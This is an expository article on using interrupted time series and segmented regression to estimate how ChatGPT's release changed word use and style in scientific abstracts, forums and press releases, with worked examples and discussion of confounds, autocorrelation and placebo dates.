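# Interrupted time series with control series as evidence that a model release changed a body of text

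## What a release study tries to find out

An interrupted time series is a method for estimating how an event with a known date affected something measured regularly. The researcher collects measurements from well before the event to well after it, projects the earlier trend forward, and compares the later measurements with that projection. Public-health researchers use the method to evaluate vaccination programmes and smoking bans. More recently, other researchers have used it to study the release of AI models, usually by measuring a large body of text, such as scientific abstracts or forum posts.

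Most of these release studies concern OpenAI's public release of its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In the months that followed, the verb "delve" became conspicuously common. Cokyasar's *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) reports 0.7 uses per million words in the abstracts of engineering articles before the release and 8.1 afterwards. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) reports that "delves" rose from 0.21 per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), by Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, examines abstracts in PubMed, an index of the biomedical literature. It reports that the share containing "delves" in the first half of 2024 was 28 times the share expected from the word's earlier trend.

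Whether a release changed a body of text, and by how much, depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Suppose ChatGPT had never appeared. If "delve" would have stayed at 0.7 uses per million words in engineering abstracts, the whole rise in its use needs explaining, and the release is the obvious candidate. If fashion alone would have carried the word to 5, the release can account for less than half of the rise.

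A corpus series is a measure taken from a body of text at regular intervals, such as the uses of a word per 10,000 words each month. The counterfactual is what that series would have done without the release. Researchers can only estimate it, and much of the disagreement between release studies comes from how they do so. A confound is anything else that moves the series at about the same time, so that its effect mixes with the effect of the release. Kobak and colleagues estimated the counterfactual for word use with a method from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths during the Covid pandemic with the number expected from earlier years.

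### Why a before-and-after average misleads

The simplest estimate of the counterfactual is the average of the years before the release. It works if the series was flat, and scientific prose is seldom flat. Cokyasar fitted a straight line to each word's yearly frequency from 2015 to 2022 and extended it to 2025, which makes it possible to set the average and the projection side by side:

| Word in engineering abstracts (uses per million words) | Average, 2015–2022 | Observed, 2023–2025 | Projected, 2023–2025 |
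|---|---|---|---|
| vital | 53.0 | 75.5 | 75.0 |
| moreover | 496.6 | 499.8 | 620.6 |
| underscore | 3.8 | 107.5 | 4.5 |

"Vital" had been climbing for years and ended up almost exactly where its earlier trend pointed, yet a before-and-after comparison shows a 42 percent rise that looks like a sizable effect. The comparison makes the opposite error with "moreover". It finds almost no change in the word's average, although the word fell about a fifth short of its projected level. Comparing before and after agrees with comparing against the projected trend only for "underscore", which was rare and nearly flat until 2022. "Delve" is a similar case, since its projection stayed below one use per million words, which makes it a persuasive but rather unrepresentative example.

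A trend that predates a model release can be mistaken for the release's effect on publication counts and readability as well as on vocabulary. Engineering journals published about 70 percent more articles per month in 2023–2025 than in 2015–2022, but this was 3.7 percent below the existing growth trend, a difference Cokyasar could not distinguish from zero. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) examines 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. Words in these papers grew longer and the prose became harder to read, but the shift began before any of their authors could have used a language model. The paper concludes that language models accelerated a long-running change but did not start it.

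A better estimate therefore projects the pre-release trend, meaning the steady direction of the series before the release date, and measures the gap between that projection and the observed series. This gap is the departure from trend. The next section covers the regression that computes it, but the analyst first has to choose how many years of earlier data to use. Cokyasar used eight years. Kobak and colleagues used only 2021 and 2022, leaving out 2023 because ChatGPT could already have affected it. Two years track the latest direction closely but don't show how much a word's frequency varies from year to year. Eight years show that variation, but using them assumes that one straight line held throughout.

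### Why there is no untreated group

A medical trial estimates its counterfactual more directly. Researchers give the drug to some patients at random and withhold it from the rest, whose results show what would have happened without it. Researchers could not randomly withhold ChatGPT, because anyone with a web browser could use it from the first day. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) notes that it had more than 100 million users within two months.

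Researchers also cannot reliably sort texts afterwards into those written with a model and those written without, because few authors disclose it. Of the engineering articles that Cokyasar sampled from 2025, 3.7 percent carried a statement that an AI tool had helped with the writing, and four in five of these came from a single publisher. Yet in a survey of 2,430 researchers that the publisher Wiley ran in August 2025, 84 percent reported using AI tools in their work. People who don't use models may also be a poor comparison group, because they read and listen to people who do. Yakura and colleagues found that "delve" had also become more frequent in unscripted podcast conversation, where speakers cannot paste in a chatbot's sentences.

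Researchers studying government reforms faced the same situation before AI. The psychologist Campbell (1969) observed in *Reforms as Experiments* that governments tend to introduce a reform everywhere at once, so "the only comparison base is the record of previous years". By then he had spent more than a decade on what he called quasi-experiments, studies that estimate the effect of an event when the researcher doesn't control who is exposed to it. The interrupted time series is one such design, and its best-known early demonstration concerned traffic deaths.

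### The Connecticut speeding study

In 1955, 324 people died in car accidents on Connecticut's highways, a record for the decade. On 23 December, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that anyone convicted of speeding would lose their licence for thirty days, or for sixty days on a second offence and indefinitely on a third. In 1956, 284 people died. Ribicoff cited the 12.3 percent reduction and called the programme "definitely worthwhile".

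Campbell and Ross challenged this claim in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (1968). They began by plotting deaths for every year from 1951 to 1959 instead of just two. The fall in 1956 was still the largest in the series, but it was only slightly larger than those in 1952, 1954 and 1958, and less than half the size of the rise that preceded it. Annual deaths in one small state vary considerably, so a drop of forty could be "more of the same". However, deaths never rose from one year to the next after the crackdown, although they had done so repeatedly before it.

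Campbell and Ross also saw a subtler problem. The governor ordered the crackdown because traffic deaths were so high in 1955, but an exceptionally high year is likely to be followed by a lower one whatever anybody does, an effect called regression toward the mean. The 1955 record may therefore have both prompted the crackdown and made the later improvement likely. Campbell and Ross contrast this with a tornado or an earthquake, which does not strike a town because of the town's earlier statistics. Model releases are closer to the tornado. OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT in response to a change in how often people used "delve", so studies of word frequencies largely avoid the flaw that troubled the Connecticut study most.

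Next they compared Connecticut's deaths per 100,000 inhabitants with those of four neighbouring states that had no crackdown: New York, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Massachusetts. At first the comparison weakened the governor's case. Death rates fell in all five states in 1956, so some of Connecticut's improvement probably came from something they shared, perhaps the weather or safer cars. The rate fell even more in Rhode Island than in Connecticut, which Campbell and Ross call a striking argument against any effect of the crackdown.

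The later years supported the opposite conclusion. From 1957 to 1959 the rate in Rhode Island climbed steadily while Connecticut's kept falling, and the gap between Connecticut and the pooled control states widened every year. A rebound from one bad year can explain a single drop, but it is unlikely to explain a gap that grows for three years. A reader with only the Connecticut series could not have distinguished this pattern from a general improvement in road safety.

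Because drivers cross state lines, the crackdown in Connecticut might also have slowed traffic in neighboring control states. That would have lowered deaths there and made the effect look smaller than it was. Campbell and Ross called this diffusion. The term here is contamination, meaning an effect of the event on the control series. More distant states would have avoided this problem, but they would have differed more from Connecticut in weather and driving habits.

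The statistical results were largely inconclusive. The analysis that the methodologist Gene Glass considered the most powerful compared Connecticut's change with that of each control state, and its result fell between the 5 and 7 percent significance levels. In 1968 Campbell and Ross concluded that there was a sustained fall in deaths but "no unequivocal proof" that the crackdown had produced it. A year later Campbell went a little further and accepted "some effect" beyond the regression artefact, mainly because of the data from 1957 to 1959. Campbell invented much of this methodology and had a known date, nine years of data and four control states, yet he reached two different verdicts on the same numbers. His case is a useful comparison when a release study reports its result with more confidence.

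### From traffic laws to model releases

The design spread to many fields. A textbook chapter by Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Quasi-Experiments*, lists applications to gun control, tax policy, workplace safety, surgery and the effects of television. Public health researchers used it especially often, because a vaccination programme or a law usually reaches a whole population and leaves no untreated group. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) teaches the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which took effect on 10 January 2005. In 59 months of hospital records, admissions for acute coronary events were about 11 percent lower after the ban than expected from the earlier pattern. *Methodology and reporting characteristics of studies using interrupted time series design* (Hudson,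 Fielding and Ramsay, 2019) reviews 116 such studies from the medical literature of 2015 alone.

On paper, a model release looks like the Italian ban because it has one date and affects a whole population. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (Hubarava and Ineichen, 2026) treats November 2022 this way for the titles and abstracts of 638,937 scientific preprints. The same design works for later models and smaller communities. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people in relationships with chatbots, uses the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as the interruption in daily measures of mood and topic on the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendisAI.

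The comparison with the Italian law is limited because the law bound everyone from its first day, whereas a release only makes a tool available, and people adopt it when they choose. Cokyasar therefore treats November 2022 as the start of broad public use of such tools rather than the arrival of one product. A departure from trend after that date measures, at best, the combined effect of public availability and what followed from it, including rival chatbots and a great deal of publicity.

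### The threat called history

Shadish and colleagues regard the confound Campbell called "history" as the major threat to most simple interrupted time series. The term refers to another event, close in time to the one under study, that could have produced the change. Lopez Bernal and colleagues explain that slow influences, such as an ageing population, do less harm than fast ones because they are already part of the trend. As a fast influence in the Italian example, they point to a new blood test for heart damage, which hospitals had been adopting since 2000 and could have altered the number of cases doctors recorded.

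Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers generated by ChatGPT five days after the launch (Liu, 2026, *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*). A monthly series cannot separate two events five days apart. If the number of answers fell that winter, people may have been asking ChatGPT instead, or the ban may have kept some answers off the site. If the vocabulary of the answers hardly changed, the ban may have kept out generated answers that would have changed it. It is also debatable whether the ban is a confound, since it would not have happened without the release. An estimate of ChatGPT's total effect on the site should include the ban's effects, but an estimate of how programmers write without such a ban should not.

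Ordinary events also cause large changes in biomedical vocabulary. Kobak and colleagues ran their calculation on earlier years and found "ebola" at 9.9 times its projected frequency in 2015 and "zika" at 40.4 times in 2017, while some Covid words exceeded a thousand times theirs. "Zika" departed further from its trend than "delves" did, with no language model involved, so the size of a departure cannot identify its cause. The excess words of the Covid years were almost all about subject matter, such as "respiratory", whereas those of 2024 were almost all matters of style, and two thirds of them were verbs. It is hard to name an epidemic or a discovery that would make scientists write "showcasing", and this is stronger evidence that chatbots were responsible than the factor of 28 for "delves".

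A release study must separate the effect of the release from the trend the series was already following, from the fluctuation around that trend, and from other events near the release date. Campbell called these threats maturation, instability and history, and noted that instability is the only one on his checklist that a test of statistical significance addresses. Projecting the earlier trend forward can account for maturation, provided the trend would have continued. To rule out another event, a researcher needs evidence from outside the series, such as a control series that the same event would also have moved.

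## How segmented regression measures a jump and a change in slope

Segmented regression, the usual way to compute a departure from trend, fits one straight line to the months before the release and another to the months after it. The earlier line, extended past the release date, is the estimate of the counterfactual. A single equation holds both lines:

y(t) = b0 + b1·t + b2·D + b3·(t − T0)·D + error

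Here y(t) is the value of the corpus series in month t, and T0 is the release month. D is 0 up to and including T0, and 1 in every later month.

Before the release, D is 0, so the two terms containing it are also 0. The line starts at b0 and rises by b1 each month, which is the pre-release trend. After the release, both terms apply. The coefficient b2 is the level shift, or how far the new line is above or below the old one at T0. The coefficient b3 is the slope change, so the line now rises by b1 + b3 each month. The error is the difference between the line and the actual value in a given month.

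Ordinary least squares, the standard fitting method, picks the four coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Wang, Nonzee and colleagues (2025) show algebraically in *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses* that b0 and b1 depend only on the months before the release. So ten more years of data after the release would make the estimate of the second line more precise but would not change the projection.

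Hubarava and Ineichen fit this equation to the monthly average of each feature of their preprint abstracts, giving more weight to months with more papers. They set D to 1 from November 2022, although ChatGPT was public for only the last day of that month. Cokyasar starts in December instead. The choice hardly matters in a series of more than a hundred months, but it could in a short one.

### A worked example

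Suppose a researcher measures a word's monthly uses per 10,000 words for 24 months before a release and 12 months after it, so T0 = 24. The regression gives b0 = 10, b1 = 0.10, b2 = 1.5 and b3 = 0.20. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the data lie exactly on the fitted lines.

In month 36 the projection is 10 + 0.10 × 36 = 13.6 and the observed value is 17.5. The departure from trend is therefore 3.9, of which 1.5 comes from the level shift and 0.20 × 12 = 2.4 comes from twelve months of extra slope.

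A before-and-after comparison of the same data shows a difference of 4.60, from an average of 11.25 before the release to 15.85 after it. Had the old trend continued, the later average would have been 13.05, so the trend accounts for 1.80 of the difference and the departure from it accounts for 2.80. The comparison therefore overstates the departure by nearly two thirds. If use of the word had been declining by 0.10 a month instead, the same departure would have produced a difference of only 1.00.

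### A common coding error

The last term of the equation multiplies D by t − T0, the number of months since the release. Some researchers multiply D by t instead. The two fitted lines and the estimates of b0, b1 and b3 stay the same, but b2 becomes the later line's value minus the earlier line's at month 0, two years before the release. In the worked example, the later line rises 0.30 a month and reaches 17.5 in month 36, so extending it back to month 0 gives 6.7, while the earlier line starts at 10. The regression returns b2 = −3.3, which is 1.5 − 0.20 × 24, and a researcher could mistake this for a fall of 3.3 at the release, when the series jumped by 1.5.

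The faulty version appeared in the 2016 tutorial by Lopez Bernal and colleagues. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) published a corrigendum that replaced t with t − T0 and fixed the tutorial's R code. Their estimate for the Italian smoking ban did not need correcting, because it came from a model with a level shift and no slope change. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Design and statistical analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies*, examined 153 studies of drug use from 2021. Only 60 gave their equation and interpreted its coefficients, and 15 of those misread b2 in this way.

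Wang and colleagues ran both codings on the smoking-ban data. The correct one gave a level shift of −0.25 admissions per 1,000 people (p = 0.002). With D multiplied by t, b2 was −0.29 (p = 0.18). The two estimates are close because the slope barely changed after the ban, but extending the later line back three years made the second far less certain. So a researcher could have drawn opposite conclusions about an immediate effect from the same fitted lines.

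A smaller problem remains even with correct coding. As a textbook author blogging as nickchk explains in *Textbooks (Including Mine) Are a Little Wrong about Interrupted Time Series*, the coefficient b2 is the gap at T0, one step before the first month of later data. In the worked example b2 is 1.5, but the gap in month 25 is already 1.7, and the series rises by 1.8 between months 24 and 25 because it also gains a month of its old trend. The blog post uses simulated unemployment figures with a built-in jump of 10 percentage points at the start of the Covid pandemic. The regression returned 10.7 because it extended a steep curve back by one month. The discrepancy grows with the slope and the length of the period, so it matters more for yearly word counts than for monthly ones.

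### Jump, slope or average

A researcher can summarise the same fit by its level shift, its slope change or its average departure from trend, and these summaries can lead to different conclusions. All four series below depart from trend by the same average amount over the twelve months after the release.

| Series | Level shift | Slope change per month | Average departure | Departure in month 36 |
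|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting jump | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Worked example | 1.5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Gradual climb | 0 | 0.43 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Dip, then climb | −1.1 | 0.60 | 2.8 | 6.1 |

The level shift shows whether the series moved at once. It suits a law such as the Italian smoking ban but would miss a gradual climb. The slope change shows whether, and how fast, the series is moving away from its old path, but it would miss a lasting jump. The average departure measures how much more of something the texts contained over a chosen period, whatever the shape of the change, but it depends heavily on the period. Cokyasar reports that 31 words typical of language models appeared 82 percent more often than projected between March 2023 and December 2025. In 2025 alone they appeared 55.4 times per 10,000 words against a projected 27.0, about twice as often. The 82 percent average does not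 show that the gap was still widening.

A single coefficient may not be enough to detect a change, as "delve" shows. In the abstracts Hubarava and Ineichen studied, use of "delve" rose sharply and then receded. A straight line through a rise and a fall can have much the same slope as the line before it, and the estimated slope changes for "delve" were slightly negative and not statistically significant. Anyone reading only that coefficient would conclude that use of the best-known marker word had not changed. Hubarava and Ineichen therefore also calculated the average excess over the projection for 2023 and 2024. They found a significant excess in 174 of 304 combinations of feature and corpus, often for words with no lasting change in slope. For some features of sentence structure, the change instead appeared mainly in the slope.

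They also report slope changes in an unusual unit, the change per year divided by the feature's standard deviation before the release. The word "across" scores 6.10 in abstracts on artificial intelligence and 3.10 in medical ones. This unit allows comparison between features as different as em-dashes and sentence length, but a feature that hardly varied before 2022 can get a high score from a small absolute change.

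Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise researchers to decide what shape of change they expect before looking at the data. A researcher who tries a jump, a change in slope and a lagged response, then picks whichever fits best, is more likely to mistake a chance fluctuation for an effect.

### Seasons, straight lines and logs

Many corpus series follow a yearly rhythm, because of conference deadlines, for example. A researcher whose data after the release covered only December 2022 to March 2023 would be comparing one winter with several whole years. Researchers usually add eleven indicators to the equation, one for each month except January, so that the regression estimates how much a typical February or March differs from a typical January. Another option is a pair of sine and cosine waves, which needs fewer coefficients. When Lopez Bernal and colleagues added such waves to their analysis of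 the smoking ban, the estimated fall in heart admissions changed only from 10.6 to 11.5 percent.

Some apparent seasonal patterns come from record-keeping. About 8.5 percent of the articles in Cokyasar's monthly journals had a publication date of 1 January only because the databases recorded just the year. These articles produced a false peak every January, and Cokyasar removed them from the monthly series. January indicators would have absorbed a constant peak but not one whose size varied from year to year. Cokyasar also added a single indicator for the months from March 2020 to June 2021 so that the pandemic's disruption would not distort the slope of the trend.

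A harder choice is whether to model the pre-release trend as a straight line. A straight line rises by the same amount every month, but use of a fashionable word may grow by the same percentage instead. Suppose a word went from 10 to 20 uses per 10,000 words in the 24 months before a release. Twelve months after the release, a straight line predicts 25 uses and steady percentage growth predicts 28.3. An observed value of 28 would be 3 above the straight line but almost exactly on the growth curve. The pre-release data may not show which shape is right, because halfway through the 24 months the two differ by less than one use (15 against 14.1), which ordinary month-to-month variation could easily hide.

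Taking the natural logarithm of the series turns steady percentage growth into a straight line, and exponentiating the coefficients then gives ratios. A level shift of 0.10 on the log scale means a jump of about 10.5 percent. This transformation fails when a month contains no uses of the word, because zero has no logarithm. Poisson regression, a method for counts, avoids this by modelling the logarithm of the expected count, and it can also adjust for the length of each text.

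*The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (Czuma, 2026) applies Poisson regression to 146,132 press releases that members of the US Congress issued between 2021 and 2025. The frequency of unspaced em-dashes was almost flat before ChatGPT's release, with a yearly growth ratio of 1.01. The level-shift ratio was 0.76, a drop of about a quarter at the release date. The slope-change ratio was 1.43, so the frequency then grew by roughly 45 percent a year (1.01 × 1.43).

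The shape of the fitted line probably explains much of the drop. Yearly frequencies per 1,000 characters were 0.104 in 2022, 0.105 in 2023, 0.116 in 2024 and 0.217 in 2025. A line with a single growth rate for the whole period after the release has to start too low to fit the 2025 rise, as in the dip-then-climb row of the table. Using logs can correct for steady percentage growth, but no choice of scale turns three nearly flat years and a near doubling into one straight line.

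### Autocorrelation

Each coefficient has a standard error, which estimates how much the coefficient would vary by chance. Researchers usually treat an effect as statistically significant when it is at least about twice its standard error. The ordinary formula for the standard error assumes that each month's deviation from the trend is independent of the last month's. In a body of text this is often false, because a popular topic or writing fashion lasts for several months, so neighbouring months tend to deviate in the same direction. This tendency is called autocorrelation. When two months in a row are high, the formula may be counting one event twice.

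In the simplest model each month's error equals some fraction ρ of the previous month's error plus fresh random noise. Errors one month apart then have a correlation of ρ, errors two months apart ρ², and so on. For the average of a long run of months, these correlations multiply the variance by

1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

At ρ = 0.5, the variance of the average is 3 times what the ordinary formula gives. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so the ordinary formula makes it too small by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. A long monthly series then estimates its average only as precisely as a third as many independent months would. An average that appears to be 2.5 standard errors from zero is about 1.4 away, which is not significant at the usual 5% level.

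There are two broad ways to handle autocorrelation. Newey–West standard errors don't change the fitted lines but widen the uncertainty around them to account for correlations between months up to a chosen distance apart. Hubarava and Ineichen set this distance to six months, and Cokyasar to twelve. Other methods model the autocorrelation directly, which can change the coefficients as well as their standard errors.

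In *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021) examined how much the choice of statistical method matters in practice. They took 190 series from published public-health studies, 137 of them by reading the points off printed graphs, and fitted the same segmented equation to each series by six methods. In 4 to 25 percent of the series, depending on which two methods they compared, the result was statistically significant at the 5 percent level under one method but not the other.

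The widest disagreement was between Newey–West and restricted maximum likelihood (REML) with a correction for short series. The level shift was significant only under Newey–West in 20 percent of the series, and only under corrected REML in 1 percent. Cokyasar and Hubarava and Ineichen all use Newey–West, the more lenient method. The comparison overstates the problem for their results, because their series are long, while half of Turner and colleagues' had 41 points or fewer. Turner and colleagues also applied Newey–West with an adjustment only for correlation between adjacent months. Still, a p-value just under 0.05 from a short corpus series is weak evidence.

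Autocorrelation is also hard to detect in short series, where it does the most harm. In the 31 series with at least 100 points, the median REML estimate of ρ was 0.23, which makes the ordinary standard error of a long-run average too small by a factor of about 1.3. A quarter of these series had estimates above 0.57, so the example's value of 0.5 is high but not unusual. In series of fewer than about a dozen points, all the methods tended to return negative estimates. A test that finds no autocorrelation in a year of monthly data is therefore very weak evidence that there is none.

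Turner and colleagues recommend that researchers commit to a statistical method in advance. None of the 200 studies from which they drew their series reported a published protocol. A researcher can also check the standard errors by running the same regression on dates when no model was released and counting how often it returns a significant effect.

### Writing complexity in stories, local news and abstracts

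In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues used the method to study whether people's writing had become more alike since ChatGPT's release, a broader question than the frequency of a word. They collected 318,490 stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, 379,583 articles from the local news site Patch, and 80,238 abstracts on computational linguistics and computer vision from the preprint repository arXiv. All three collections begin in January 2018. The Reddit and arXiv texts run to November 2024, and the Patch articles stop a year earlier.

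They calculated five measures of complexity for each text, including vocabulary richness, the share of distinct words and the distance between grammatically linked words. For each month, they took the variance of each measure across all the texts and averaged the five variances. A high average means the month's texts differed widely in complexity, and a falling average means the texts were becoming more alike in complexity.

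Their regression has the same three terms as the equation above, named Time (the pre-release trend), ONSET (the level shift) and POST (the slope change). POST counts time from the launch, which avoids the coding error. They fitted the regression by generalised least squares, with each month's error depending on the previous month's.

| Texts | Pre-release trend | Level shift | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
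| Reddit stories | −0.0002 (p = 0.11) | +0.42 (p = 0.10) | −0.0021 (p < 0.001) |
| Patch news | +0.0003 (p = 0.001) | −1.41 (p < 0.001) | −0.0022 (p = 0.049) |
| arXiv abstracts | −0.0008 (p < 0.001) | −0.04 (p = 0.70) | −0.0014 (p < 0.001) |

The study's most consistent result is that the slope became more negative in all three collections. The evidence for a sudden change is much weaker. Sourati and colleagues write that the release coincided with "a sharp drop in variability", but only the Patch articles show one. The estimated jump is positive for Reddit and close to zero for the abstracts, which were already converging before the release.

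The sizes of the estimates are hard to interpret because Sourati and colleagues do not state their units. They describe the time variable as months, which would make the drop at Patch equal to about 640 months, or more than fifty years, of the extra decline that followed it. If the variable actually counts days, the drop equals about 21 months of that decline, which is far more plausible. The standard errors also suggest days, because those for the level shift are roughly thirty times too large, relative to those for the trend, for a monthly series. The significance tests do not depend on the unit, but a reader cannot safely use the coefficients to say how much diversity writing has lost.

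Sourati and colleagues also estimated the share of AI-written texts in each month with Binoculars, a program that detects machine-generated prose. They used a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series improve predictions of another beyond what that series' own past provides. The share of AI text helped to predict the variance for the Reddit stories and the abstracts but not for Patch (p = 0.11). Patch was the only collection with a sudden drop, and the lack of a detectable link to AI use makes that drop harder to attribute to people writing with chatbots. They suggest that editorial routines limited direct use, and that writers may still have absorbed the style from what they read. However, the Patch test was weak because it used 20 months of past values from a series of only 71 months, which left very little data for detecting a link.

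An experiment gives firmer support for the mechanism, because it shows that polishing by a model can make texts more alike, which the time series cannot show. Sourati and colleagues had three language models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts, all from before ChatGPT. In most cases the variance of complexity fell. It went from 0.0090 to 0.0070 when GPT-3.5 rephrased the abstracts, and it halved when Llama 3 rephrased the stories. The exceptions include the abstracts that Llama 3 revised for grammar, where the variance rose, though not significantly. The experiment does not measure how many writers on Reddit or arXiv polished their texts with a model, or how much of the model's wording they kept.

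Sourati and colleagues did not preregister the time-series analysis, which has no seasonal terms and no control series. A control series would add further terms to the equation. They fitted a straight line to a quantity that cannot fall below zero, so the decline in the abstracts would have had to level off eventually. If it was already starting to level off in 2022, the projection is too low and the regression understates the convergence after the release. If the earlier decline was speeding up instead, some of the apparent slope change is the old trend continuing.

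## Pre-release fluctuations and false release dates

In an interrupted time series, researchers use the months before a release to estimate the trend they project and to measure how much the series moves when there is no release. Without the second measurement, they cannot tell whether a departure from trend is large for that series. Movement around the pre-release trend is called pre-release fluctuation. Least squares regression does not separate it from the trend, because it fits a line to all the values, including any odd months that happen to fall just before the release.

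### How a brief dip becomes a release effect

Suppose a word appears 10 times per 10,000 words in every month of the two years before a model release, except the last three months, when it appears 9 times. After the release, it returns to 10 and stays there for a year, but the release had no effect on it.

The three low months pull the end of the fitted line down, giving it a slope of −0.027 a month. Extended past the release, the line predicts 9.53 for month 25 and 9.23 for month 36. The observed value is 10 in both months, so the word seems to exceed its projection by 0.47 and then by 0.77. The gap grows because the line keeps falling, but a reader could easily mistake the growth for people gradually adopting a new tool.

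The significance test does not reveal the mistake. Segmented regression on these 36 months gives a level shift of 0.44 with an ordinary standard error of 0.17, which is significant at the 5 percent level (p ≈ 0.015). Correcting the standard error for autocorrelation would not fix the error in the fitted line.

The size of the false effect also depends on when the dip occurs. If the three low months come at the start of the two years, the line slopes upwards and the release seems to have reduced the word's use by 0.22 in month 25 and 0.52 in month 36. If they come in the middle, the line stays almost flat and the false effect is only about 0.1.

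For any one word, such a dip just before a release is bad luck. But a researcher who screens thousands of words and ranks them by departure from trend will tend to find words with these chance dips near the top of the list.

### How far back the data should go

A dip before the release matters less when the pre-release period is longer. The online textbook chapter *Interrupted Time Series* gives a minimum of eight measurements before the event and eight after it. The table below applies the same three-month dip to a pre-release period of that minimum length and to two longer ones.

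| Months before the release | Projection, first month after | False effect, first month | False effect, twelfth month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.82 | 1.18 | 3.14 |
| 24 | 9.53 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| 96 | 9.88 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

With eight months of earlier data, the false effect after a year is nearly a third of the word's actual frequency, but it almost disappears with eight years of data, the span Cokyasar used.

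But a long pre-release period biases the estimate if the trend changes within it. Suppose a word stayed at 10 uses for five years, rose by 0.1 a month for the next three, and kept rising at that rate after the release. A line fitted to all eight years predicts 12.6 uses a year after the release, when the actual figure is 14.8, so it shows a false effect of 2.2. A line fitted to only the last two years would have predicted 14.8 exactly. No rule about length prevents both this error and the errors of a short period, so it is sensible to report the estimate for several starting points.

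The start date can also matter when a collection's first year contains few papers. Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, examined 69,632 papers on medRxiv, a preprint server for the health sciences that opened in 2019. Em-dashes appeared in the Discussion sections of about 4 percent of papers from 2020, 2021 and 2022. The figure for 2019 was 6 percent, but only 869 papers from that year were eligible. A regression that included 2019 and weighted every quarter equally would have found a declining trend, which would have lowered the projection and enlarged the apparent effect of ChatGPT. Czuma had limited the main analysis to full calendar years from 2020 and registered that plan before computing any results.

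Any study of November 2022 that looks back more than two or three years also has to account for the Covid pandemic. Cokyasar's separate indicator for the worst months is one solution. In the worked example, an indicator for the three low months would make the line flat again and remove the false effect. This is legitimate only if the researcher has a reason to single out those months that doesn't come from the series itself, because otherwise they are choosing which data to set aside after seeing them.

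Another solution is to drop the texts about the pandemic. Czuma did this as a check, removing about 30 percent of the papers, and the estimated rise in em-dash use changed from 7.35 to 7.60 percentage points. This accounts for the subject matter but not for changes in who was writing or how hurriedly they wrote. For some collections there is no good solution. The medical preprints that Hubarava and Ineichen studied begin in June 2019, so 32 of their 41 pre-release months came after February 2020. Their projection for medicine therefore extends a trend from the pandemic into years when the pandemic was ending.

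### Rerunning the analysis at dates when nothing happened

A false release date, or placebo date, is a date on which nobody released a model that could have affected the texts. The researcher discards all data from the real release onwards, picks an earlier date, and runs the same regression as if a release had happened then. The true effect is zero, so any estimated effect comes from fluctuation, drift that the straight line misses, or a fault in the method. The researcher repeats this at many dates to see where the real estimate falls among the false ones.

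The real estimate's position among the false ones gives a p-value. The researcher counts the false estimates at least as large as the real one, adds one for the real estimate, and divides by the total number of estimates, including the real one. With 19 false dates, a real estimate larger than all the false ones gets 1/20, or 0.05. With fewer than 19, the test cannot reach the 5 percent level however large the effect is. *Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan* (2025), a small study, used six comparison areas, which by themselves allow no p-value below 1/7, or 0.14. Adding seven false dates lowered the limit to 1/14, or 0.07, which is still above 0.05.

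Adding more dates helps less than the formula suggests, because their windows overlap. If each estimate uses 12 months before the date and 12 after it, eight years of earlier data contain 73 possible false dates, which seems to allow a p-value as low as 1/74. But neighbouring windows share 23 of their 24 months, so one odd winter affects dozens of estimates. Only four windows fit into eight years without overlapping, and 19 would require 38 years of data. Because of this overlap, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), who reran their analysis at 66 false dates in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, declined to use the spread of the results as a standard error.

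The ranking itself is also a problem because it assumes that, without an effect, the real date is as likely as any other to produce the largest estimate. *Permutation-based tests for discontinuities in event studies* (2020) explains that the standard theory behind such tests doesn't apply to time series whose neighbouring values depend on each other. The paper proves an alternative result, but for observations closely spaced around the event, unlike monthly word counts. The p-value from false dates is therefore best treated as a rough description of how unusual the real estimate is.

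The windows should be the same length at the false dates as at the real one. An estimate from 12 months on each side varies more than one from 40, so shorter windows at the false dates make a real effect look less unusual than it is.

### A jump that passed one test and failed the other

Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth*, ran both tests on the same data and got very different answers. They studied how a website change, rather than a model release, affected web traffic. In January 2026 their company, Glasp, reworked its question-and-answer pages about YouTube videos to attract more visitors from ChatGPT, for example by rewriting titles as questions and merging pages with duplicate addresses.

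ChatGPT was sending more visitors to websites generally, so a rise in visits to the reworked pages would have been weak evidence that the rework had an effect. For each week, Watanabe and Nakayashiki divided the visits ChatGPT sent to the reworked pages by the visits it sent to the rest of the site. They fitted a segmented regression to the logarithm of this ratio, with 26 weeks before the change and 21 after it. The ratio jumped by a factor of 1.82 in January (95 percent interval 1.31 to 2.54; p = 0.001 with Newey–West standard errors).

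They then estimated the same jump at every candidate date within the 26 earlier weeks. On the log scale, the real jump was 0.60, while the false jumps averaged 0.24 and the largest in either direction was 0.65. This comparison gave a p-value of 0.16, and they describe the effect as "suggestive, not conclusive".

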